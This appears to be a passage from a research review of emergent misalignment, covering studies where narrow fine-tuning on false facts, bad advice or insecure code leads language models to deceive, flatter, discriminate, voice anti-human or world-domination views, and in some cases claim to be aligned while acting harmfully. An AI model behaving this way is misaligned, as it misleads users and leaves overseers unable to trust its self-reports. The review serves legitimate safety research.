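Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can cause misalignment even if the answers are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules. They had a model write the answers and then rewrite them three times to make them worse, and sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the mildest answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

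The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest maths errors and more than 60% of the time after training on the worst. Training on the worst errors caused little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers had been less believable to the model beforehand.

However, as answers become more wrong, absurdity increases along with disbelief. A person who says the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or trolling, and the model might have learned that attitude from the worst answers.

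A second experiment mostly avoids this problem by changing one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model already knew, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and created two false datasets for each. In the "instructed" version, they told the model that wrote the answers to assume a false claim and never admit it was false. In the "immersive" version, they instead described to that model a world in which the claim was true, such as one where Remain had won. They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers.

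They then used a truth probe to measure how far the true fact still outranked the false one inside the trained model:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

If the true statements average 3, the false ones 1 and the spread is 2, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means that the false statements average higher than the true ones. All the trained models output the false fact, but those with more surviving belief in the true one were more misaligned. For the instructed data, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. The immersive data caused less misalignment than the instructed data for 11 of the 12 facts.

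The researchers conclude that misalignment comes from saying what the model doesn't believe. It could instead come from traces of deliberate deception in the instructed answers, since their author was told to mislead. A simple classifier based on word counts told the two kinds of text apart 89% of the time, but it did little better than chance on a fact it hadn't seen, so any such traces aren't obvious differences in vocabulary. The probe may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds, as it seemed to in Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical characters.

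If disbelief is the cause, role-play fine-tuning could carry the same risk. Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin model produced old scientific errors that its internal truth scores hardly supported. A character might reduce the risk by giving the false statements a setting where they make sense, as the immersive data did, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test characters.

Results from the models trained on false facts also support the distinction between misalignment and lost refusals. Two of these models still gave almost no help with harmful requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the false Brexit claim scored 0.042 on these requests, compared with 0.020 for its true-fact control. The model trained on a false claim about German cannabis law scored 0.018, compared with 0.038 for its control. Filtering the training data with Llama Guard wouldn't have prevented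 the misalignment, because it flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, compared with 75.8% of the bad medical advice.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to separately measure changes such as increased prejudice and reduced truthfulness, which eight questions about wishes and world domination can't detect. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, using 3,202 items.

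Three of the behaviours are discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The discrimination items are unanswerable questions about people, like those in *ImplicitBBQ*. The hallucination items cover common misconceptions and general knowledge. The sycophancy items test whether the model accepts a user's wrong answer, abandons a right one when challenged, or adjusts its opinions to match the user's politics.

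If a model trained on insecure code then writes malware, its behaviour hasn't spread to a new domain. To exclude these cases, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the test items by subject and checked the labels by hand. They then tested each model only on subjects absent from its training data. If fewer than 100 items remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour from the model's average. Three of the training datasets covered so many subjects that models trained on them lost about half the test items, and these models' averages left out hallucination, sycophancy and weapons questions entirely.

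For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. They report each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table gives the average shifts for the harmful data and the controls. The last column gives the average published increase across the eight models, in percentage points and without this adjustment.

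| Behaviour | Shift, harmful data | Shift, controls | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 21 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 | 19 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 21 |
| Anti-human views | 0.23 | 0.00 | 23 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 21 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 16 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 11 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 | 5 |

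Discrimination and hallucination rose substantially on subjects that the training data didn't cover, and barely changed in the controls. This is good evidence that narrow training can affect how a model portrays people and whether it repeats misconceptions. The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed, since models became more likely to echo the user's politics but no more likely to give in when a user asked if they were sure.

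Domingues and colleagues emphasise deception, which had the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets. Much of that prominence comes from the adjustment, because the original models already deceived in 40% to 70% of the test answers, so a modest increase used up much of the remaining room. In percentage points, deception ranks sixth of the eight behaviours on Llama-3.3-70B and seventh on Ministral-3-14B. The judges were also less reliable on deception. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with a human rater was 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for hallucination.

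### Misalignment or lost ability

A model that loses capability might state more falsehoods without any change in character. EMERGE checks for this with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, all scored without a judge. The harmful datasets lowered these scores by 1.4 points on average, and the controls raised them by 0.1. The shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination were only weakly related to lost ability, with correlations between −0.27 and −0.04.

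Lost ability therefore doesn't explain the general pattern, but it may exaggerate the worst case. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest average shift (0.57), but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points. The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers, so they cover only part of these models' output. Recalculating the shifts using only items with usable answers both before and after training gave almost the same results.

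Averaged over all eight behaviours, refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points for any model. Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more after training, while its anti-human answers rose by 24 points. But this average can hide a large fall in refusals where refusing matters most. Ministral's harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 58 points, so some models probably gave more anti-human answers and more harmful answers to dangerous requests.

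The controls are limited because they use ordinary good answers, which are harmless but also close to what the model would have said anyway. Gupta and colleagues' results with odd but harmless data suggest that unfamiliar training text can cause some misalignment without harmful content. A second control with strange, harmless answers to the same prompts would show how much of each shift comes from strangeness.

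The insecure-code dataset is the weakest case, because it and its secure-code control have fewer than 5% of their prompts in common. Ministral shifted by 0.28 after training on the secure code, while no other control in the study produced a shift above 0.09. Training on code may itself explain some of the change, at least in that model.

### Some models barely learned the lesson

Two recent models appeared almost unaffected, with average shifts of 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. These results may not mean that newer models in general resist emergent misalignment.

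A further check in the same study undermines that conclusion, because it suggests that two of the models barely learned the narrow behaviour and so had little to spread. After training to make up facts, Ministral and Llama did so in nearly every possible case on new subjects, while Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.01 and Qwen3.8-27B not at all. Only 23 test questions remained for this check, but the same two models also barely became sycophantic after training on sycophancy.

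Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture limited what LoRA could change, since the adapters reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Training strength may also matter. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high on the slightly older Qwen3.6-27B and got misalignment rates above 60%. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as models fitted their training data more closely. Researchers comparing models therefore need to check how well each one learned the narrow task.

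The effect of model size is unsettled for similar reasons. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that size helped predict which models were susceptible to fine-tuning on insecure code, and that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. EMERGE shows no clear relationship with size, but it includes only eight models and one training run for each combination.

### Same rate, different harms

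Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions to their 104 fine-tuned models. The resulting rate predicted how much a model had changed overall (rank correlation 0.84), but it was poor at predicting which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28, whereas repeated measurements of a single model differed by about 0.07.

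The eight questions give a model little opportunity to show some kinds of harm. A question about ruling the world invites anti-human views, and the rate on the eight questions explains 79% of the variation in those views. It explains only 28% of the variation in deception, which the benchmark tests by pressuring a model to deny a fact it has been given. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but a discrimination shift of 0.18, and those fine-tuned on wrong maths had a rate of zero but a deception shift of 0.31.

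The pairs with identical rates probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. There are 1,317 such pairs, which is possible only if many of the 104 models have the same rate, presumably zero, and the test can't distinguish between models that score zero. At higher rates, the models' profiles looked more alike.

The behaviours also tended to rise together. A single common factor explained 77.5% of the variation in the shifts once the researchers had removed differences between datasets. Fine-tuning that strengthened a general harmful character would produce this pattern, but a general loss of safety training could produce a similar one.

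### How much depends on the scoring

Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways to see how much the misalignment rate would change. For a model trained on bad legal advice, 26.9% of answers were misaligned when only alignment scores below 30 counted, and 42.0% when a score of exactly 30 also counted. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30.

Averaging over the judge's possible scores avoids this. Suppose a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20. Its most likely score is 30, which counts as misaligned under one rule but not the other. The average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, which counts as misaligned under both. With averaging, the legal-advice model's rate was 32.7% under either rule.

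Changing the judge has a comparable effect. For the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, the misalignment rate was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. Across all combinations of judge and rule, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The standard instructions also include a warning that the answers may be harmful, which could make the judge more likely to label them misaligned.

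The format of the answer also matters. Dickson found that 0.42% of answers were misaligned in ordinary prose, compared with 0.96% when the prompt required JSON, a structured data format. The difference is only about one more misaligned answer in 200, but it shows that a model's misalignment rate isn't fixed.

Model rankings depend less on the scoring method than percentages do. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and the order of their eight models barely changed. Their two judges also ranked the models in the same order.

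### Which claims hold up

The claim that narrow fine-tuning can cause harm in unrelated domains still holds after these checks. With EMERGE's harmful data, the average shift was 0.23, compared with −0.02 for the controls, and neither overlapping subjects nor lost ability can explain a gap that large. The harm extends beyond lurid answers about ruling the world to discrimination and factual accuracy.

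The claim that insecure code reliably makes models malicious describes GPT-4o well but does not hold for models in general. Most open models change little on the original questions, and EMERGE found changes after code training but lacked a good control. Training data can be dangerous even when it is not harmful in itself, given the results for harmless falsehoods and odd tastes. Differences of a few percentage points between studies mean very little unless the studies used the same judge, threshold and answer format.

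## Does a shared harmful character explain the spread?

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model already contains a harmful character from pretraining, and narrow training strengthens that character, including habits the training didn't target. This is probably the most developed explanation, but Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of the spread as an open question.

The shared-character explanation combines three claims: the model's activations contain a direction that tracks harmful behaviour, the direction causes that behaviour after fine-tuning, and it amounts to a coherent character with stable traits and a consistent picture of itself. Researchers have strong evidence that such directions exist and that adding them to a model's activations makes the model harmful. The evidence that fine-tuning depends on them is good but covers few models, and the evidence for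 one coherent character is weak.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the character inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how active that direction is. Training makes the sum match the activation while keeping almost every f at zero. If the dictionary holds (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), the activation (3,4) can be written as 3 × (1,0) + 4 × (0,1) or as 5 × (0.6,0.8). Training favours the second because it needs only one active direction. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature, and they can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

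Wang and colleagues learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and averaged each feature's activity.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model toward each candidate and the fine-tuned models away from it, to see which candidates changed behaviour.
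4. They read the texts that most activated the features that passed this test.

Ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that give the model a persona. The change in its activity separated their misaligned models from their aligned ones without error. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests still found no misalignment at that level.

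The same team tested the erosion account by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Erosion can't explain this, because the model had no refusal training to erode.

Researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bad answers. The misalignment still spread, even though a reward is only a number and can't carry hidden traits from another model's text. References to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models, while the original model's reasoning often included references to its role as ChatGPT.

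The ten features don't all represent the same harmful character, though. Several concern sarcasm or satire, and one responds to ironic lists of what not to do. Steering toward the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering toward the satire feature produced factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed different mixtures of harm, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

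Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. This supports the suspicion that a model trained to say the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico may partly be learning to joke.

### The same search in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant. Adding one jailbreak feature to an aligned Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of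 the models.

Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect isn't a general result of steering. But only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by meaning caused it, and a bigger rise during fine-tuning didn't predict a bigger effect. The features that did cause misalignment also produced different kinds of harm. One feature in Gemma 2 led to declarations about ruling the world, and another led to strict rules about gender.

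Subtracting a feature tests the causal claim better than adding it does. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had been best at causing misalignment didn't reliably remove the misalignment from the fine-tuned models. A feature may therefore be able to cause misalignment without being the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

### Persona vectors and the training data

A sparse autoencoder finds features first and leaves people to interpret them. Persona vectors begin with a named trait instead. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and adapt it to models that haven't been post-trained:

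1. Write prompts that bring out a trait, such as evil, and matching prompts that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Use a judge model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The resulting vector can be used to screen training data before anyone trains on it. For each question x, the model reads the training answer y and its own usual answer y′. With a for the average activation over an answer and v for the persona vector scaled to length 1, the score for the dataset is

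projection difference = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

If the training answers average 3 along the evil vector and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more likely and the model's own less likely, so this difference predicts how the model's activations will move. Chen and colleagues also found that movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait the finished model showed.

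Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, after 0.22% of its pretraining, and those vectors still steered the finished chat model. This is good evidence that a model contains such directions long before narrow fine-tuning. The vectors changed a lot, though, since the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The study included no narrow fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning uses these directions.

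Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a limit to screening data this way. When they trained Qwen3.6-27B on increasingly wrong answers, the model moved further along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the same three traits were already visible in the training data. This result supports the method, but their two versions of each false fact scored about the same on all eight vectors they tried, even though the versions caused different amounts of misalignment. The vectors could be used to detect that the data were false, but not to predict how much harm the data would do. The researchers attribute the harm to the model's disbelief in the data, which a trait score for the data doesn't measure.

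### Blocking a subspace during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most direct causal test. A subspace is a set of several directions that an experimenter adds or removes together. Nadaf extracted one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated an answer under a neutral prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects only the description of the speaker.

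Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and got similar subspaces each time. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a matching subspace for writing style.

He then intervened on the subspace in several ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
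| Removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to a model with no harmful training | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector |
| Removed from the weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

The gradient determines how each training step changes the weights. Removing the subspace from the gradient stops certain weights from changing along the subspace's directions, but the model can still use those directions.

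Each result alone has an easy alternative explanation. Removing the subspace might disrupt training. Adding it might cause harm through a mechanism that fine-tuning never uses, as some of Vetter and colleagues' features seem to do. The gradient result alone shows only that an intervention didn't work.

These results are stronger evidence together than separately. Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful training, so it doesn't merely describe models that were already misaligned. The same subspace was both necessary for misalignment to form and sufficient to produce it. In the gradient experiment, the model learned its narrow task nearly as well as usual and became just as misaligned, which shows that restricting those directions doesn't automatically disrupt training. This result also suggests that fine-tuning activates something the model can already express. The existing weights write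 into the subspace, so new inputs to them may be enough to produce misalignment.

The main weakness is that the model with the subspace removed also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for the narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned to give that advice, there was no bad behaviour to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the ability to represent any bad character, rather than a specific cause of misalignment. The narrow-task score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it can't resolve the question.

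The random comparison was also a weaker test than it looks. It removed the same number of directions, but a few random directions out of 5,120 probably carry much less of the model's activity than the directions they were compared with. The two kinds of removal also aren't exactly comparable, because the gradient experiment trained only two of the seven types of weight matrix that the activation experiment trained.

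The subspace overlaps considerably with the Assistant axis (a mean cosine of 0.57), but removing the subspace did not work by altering the Assistant character. Misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf repeated the experiment with that overlap taken out.

Removing the subspace only after training, while the model was answering, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on something else once the misalignment has formed, or removing the subspace this late may be a weaker intervention.

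Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, partly address the concern that an intervention might reduce misalignment only by stopping the model from learning its training task. According to Nadaf's account of their results, removing a persona direction while Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction only lowered the rate to 4.4%. When the training data was bad medical advice, removing the persona direction cut the rate from 21% to 10%. Some misalignment remained in both cases, which suggests that the direction is one cause among several.

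### Does the first training step reveal an inference about the author?

Nadaf also tested the idea behind the persona selection model, that a model treats its training data as evidence about who wrote it. He compared the insecure code from the original experiment with the same code accompanied by an educational explanation. The first training step on the unexplained code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the explained code.

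This fits an inference about the author's intent, but the difference was only about 7% as large as the shift the two shared. A first training step on ordinary harmless chat moved the model further in the same direction than insecure code did. After full training, the models also did not show the expected pattern. Those trained on the unexplained code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the explained code. Intent seems to have a small effect in this model, on top of a larger drift that Nadaf doesn't explain.

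### Directions that don't carry over

If one harmful character were behind every case, models trained on different harmful data should all shift in a similar direction. Nadaf found this pattern in three published models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

All three datasets consist of advice, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

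A single shared cause wouldn't produce this result. The two models might have learned different harmful characters, or the directions might mostly reflect the format of the data. The result is still compatible with Nadaf's finding that a reckless speaker looks similar across domains in the original model, because he used the same prompts in every domain and no fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt built their main direction from misaligned and aligned answers to the test questions. LoRA training on insecure code changed the weights along this direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict. They built a second vector by Chen and colleagues' method, without using the test answers, and the weight changes along it were close to chance. Adding this second vector could still make a model misaligned, but as with the features in Qwen and Gemma 2, it was not clear that training had used it.

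### A character implied by harmless facts

The best evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a whole character comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact fits many people, and Hitler's name never appears in the data. The model still took on his identity and became broadly misaligned.

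Training on bad advice could make a model harmful more widely simply by teaching it a general habit of being harmful, but training on facts such as a taste for Wagner can't teach that habit. These facts are linked to harmful views only through the person they describe, so the model must have used what it knew about him. A model can therefore infer a character from training data and then act like it on other subjects. This doesn't show that insecure code works the same way, because code with security flaws doesn't point to a particular person.

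*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a broader case, reporting that models fine-tuned on answers written in character changed in coherent ways that persisted across many situations and left general ability intact. According to Nadaf, these data caused stronger misalignment than data that were merely wrong. He also points out that the study's internal evidence is correlational, because it measured movement along persona vectors but did not manipulate that movement. Models trained on explicit characters may also differ from models trained on bad advice.

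### Models that behave badly and call themselves aligned

A model with a coherent character should describe itself in a way that matches its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and had a judge model rate the answers.

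| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Both groups acted badly, but the first group said so, while the other three models identified with the aligned AI every time. Weckauff and colleagues call this an inverted persona. The groups split the same way when asked to pick out their own answers from alternatives. The financial model picked 99% of its most harmful answers, while the insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones. On other questions, though, the inverted models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model.

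Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthen harmful traits without strengthening the traits that govern self-description. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment in every model. This result fits the view that the harmful behaviour comes from a loose collection of habits better than the view that it comes from a unified character.

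Deception is another possible explanation, since a dishonest character would also deny being misaligned. The flaws in the insecure-code data are hidden, while the medical, financial and sports data are openly harmful. Vetter and colleagues used legal and security answers filtered to remove obvious harm, and Weckauff and colleagues' data probably came from the same collection. The inverted models may therefore have learned to hide harm. If so, each group of models could have learned a coherent character, but the two characters would differ.

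The first group's self-descriptions may not be based on their actual conduct either. A model playing a villain can describe itself as misaligned because that fits the character.

### A loss of distinct characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and stay in character. They fine-tuned four large models on insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control. Each model then answered a 30-item morality questionnaire while playing 100 ordinary people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, answering every question ten times.

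After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. Answers for the same character also became less repeatable. A stability score fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. General knowledge didn't measurably decline, and GPT-4o got every answer right on a simple lookup task, so it could still follow the response instructions.

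Costa and Vicente then looked for the same change inside Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the resulting activations effectively varied along:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If the personas' variances along two directions are 4 and 4, the ratio is 64 / 32 = 2. If they are 7 and 1, it is 64 / 50 = 1.28, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. Moving every persona toward evil by the same amount wouldn't change the ratio. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, about seven points more than the change after fine-tuning on secure code.

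The toxic persona feature might instead mark a model that has lost the boundaries between its characters, rather than one that has selected a particular harmful character. Costa and Vicente also found that original models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. However, those high ratings could be another case of a misaligned model describing itself as good.

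The evidence for collapse is modest. Most of the lost stability also appeared after training on secure code, so fine-tuning in general causes much of it. Averaged over all 94 layers, the participation ratio differed by only half a percentage point between the insecure and secure versions, and Costa and Vicente trained only one model of each kind. If a model's characters blur together, its answers might become erratic, but that doesn't explain why they favour crime and domination. The two accounts are compatible, and Costa and Vicente present collapse as one part of emergent misalignment.

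### Villains in human-written text

If the harmful character comes from pretraining, fine-tuning a model on the documents it learned the character from might bring it back. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had found. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and what they call "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, even in other models.

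The harmful content alone was therefore not enough. Either the answer format or the language model's phrasing must have mattered. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry answers were written by people and still caused misalignment, which suggests that the format mattered. This comparison is indirect because the subject matter differs. A better test would be to put the human-written villain texts into a conversation as the assistant's answers.

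The persona selection model would predict an effect of format. An answer in the assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant, while a web page about a tyrant is evidence about the tyrant or the page's author. The result therefore counts against the idea that any text about villains brings out a villainous character in the model, but not against the character account as a whole.

### Similarity to the training data

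Li and colleagues explain the spread without a character. They collected 822 real chat prompts that a model could answer harmfully. In the original model, before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data:

distance = 1 − cosine(activation on the prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues reported the correlation at the best layer for each model and averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

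Li and colleagues argue that a general evil persona should affect responses to all prompts, whatever their distance. To test this, they compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models when a system prompt told them to be evil. The table shows the correlations between distance and harm on a wider set of prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil |
|---|---|---|
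| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

Fine-tuning clearly differs from prompting for three of the models but is almost identical to it for Olmo, so the conclusion is less general than the average suggests. A system prompt is also present in every conversation, while fine-tuning may produce a character that appears only when something in the conversation resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* describes such "conditional personas", based on models that misbehave only when certain cues are present. If so, distance could determine how strongly the character appears, and both explanations would be right.

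The format of the data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. If the model inferred a character only from the content, format should not matter this much, unless it affects how strongly the model connects the data with ordinary conversation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that even answer length can change the results of repeated harmful and corrective training.

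### Character as a shortcut

The training method also affects how often misaligned answers appear. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning 0.3%, with 3,200 answers for each. The rate was 10.4% with the smallest LoRA adapter and 1.3% with the largest, although larger adapters generally learned to write insecure code better.

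One proposed explanation is that a small adapter can't build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it relies on a harmful character that the model already has. An adapter with more capacity can learn the narrow task directly. This would explain how training on the same data can cause harmful behaviour well beyond code in one model but only insecure code in another, even if both contain the character.

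Training on bad medical advice fits the pattern less well, because it caused about 22% misaligned answers even with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that its effect depends on both capacity and how far the training task is from ordinary conversation, which is close to Li and colleagues' account. The comparison of adapter sizes used one training run per size, and the smaller Qwen models showed no such trend.

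## What the remedies achieve and what they show about the cause

Each remedy changes something specific, so its results are also evidence about the cause. If the erosion account is right, keeping a model close to its original state should protect it, whichever character it learns. If the character account is right, teaching the model a better character should help, even with few examples of refusal. Because a remedy can work for reasons its designers didn't intend, the control conditions are often more informative than the main result.

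### Limiting how far role-play training moves a model

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the experiment with 95 characters, designed SaRFT to limit how far a model can change on the training examples most likely to damage safety. For each question x and in-character answer y, it compares the answer's probability under the original model with no system prompt (π_ref), with a description of the role (π_role), and with the role plus unsafe instructions (π_unsafe):

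role score = log π_role(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

unsafe score = log π_unsafe(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

SaRFT selects an example if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −50 under the original model, −40 with the role prompt and −35 with the unsafe prompt. Subtracting −50 from each prompted value gives a role score of 10 and an unsafe score of 15, so SaRFT selects the example. Because both scores subtract the same −50, the selection depends only on which prompt gives the answer a higher log-probability.

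Training then minimises a combined loss:

loss = L_CE + λ × L_KL

L_CE is the usual fine-tuning loss over all the examples. L_KL covers only the selected examples and is the kind of drift penalty that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. The model still trains on the selected answers but is penalised for changing much to produce them.

The table gives average refusal rates on harmful requests for models trained on ten characters.

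| Model | Before role training | Ordinary role training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Llama's role-play score rose from 21.5 to 26.9 with SaRFT and to 26.6 with ordinary training, so the extra safety did not reduce role-play quality.

The controls suggest that most of this gain has little to do with the character. Llama refused 82.9% of harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to an equally large random set of examples, and 82.3% when they applied it only to examples that SaRFT had not selected. About ten of the 14 points that SaRFT recovered therefore came from holding the model near its original state on almost any data, as the erosion account predicts.

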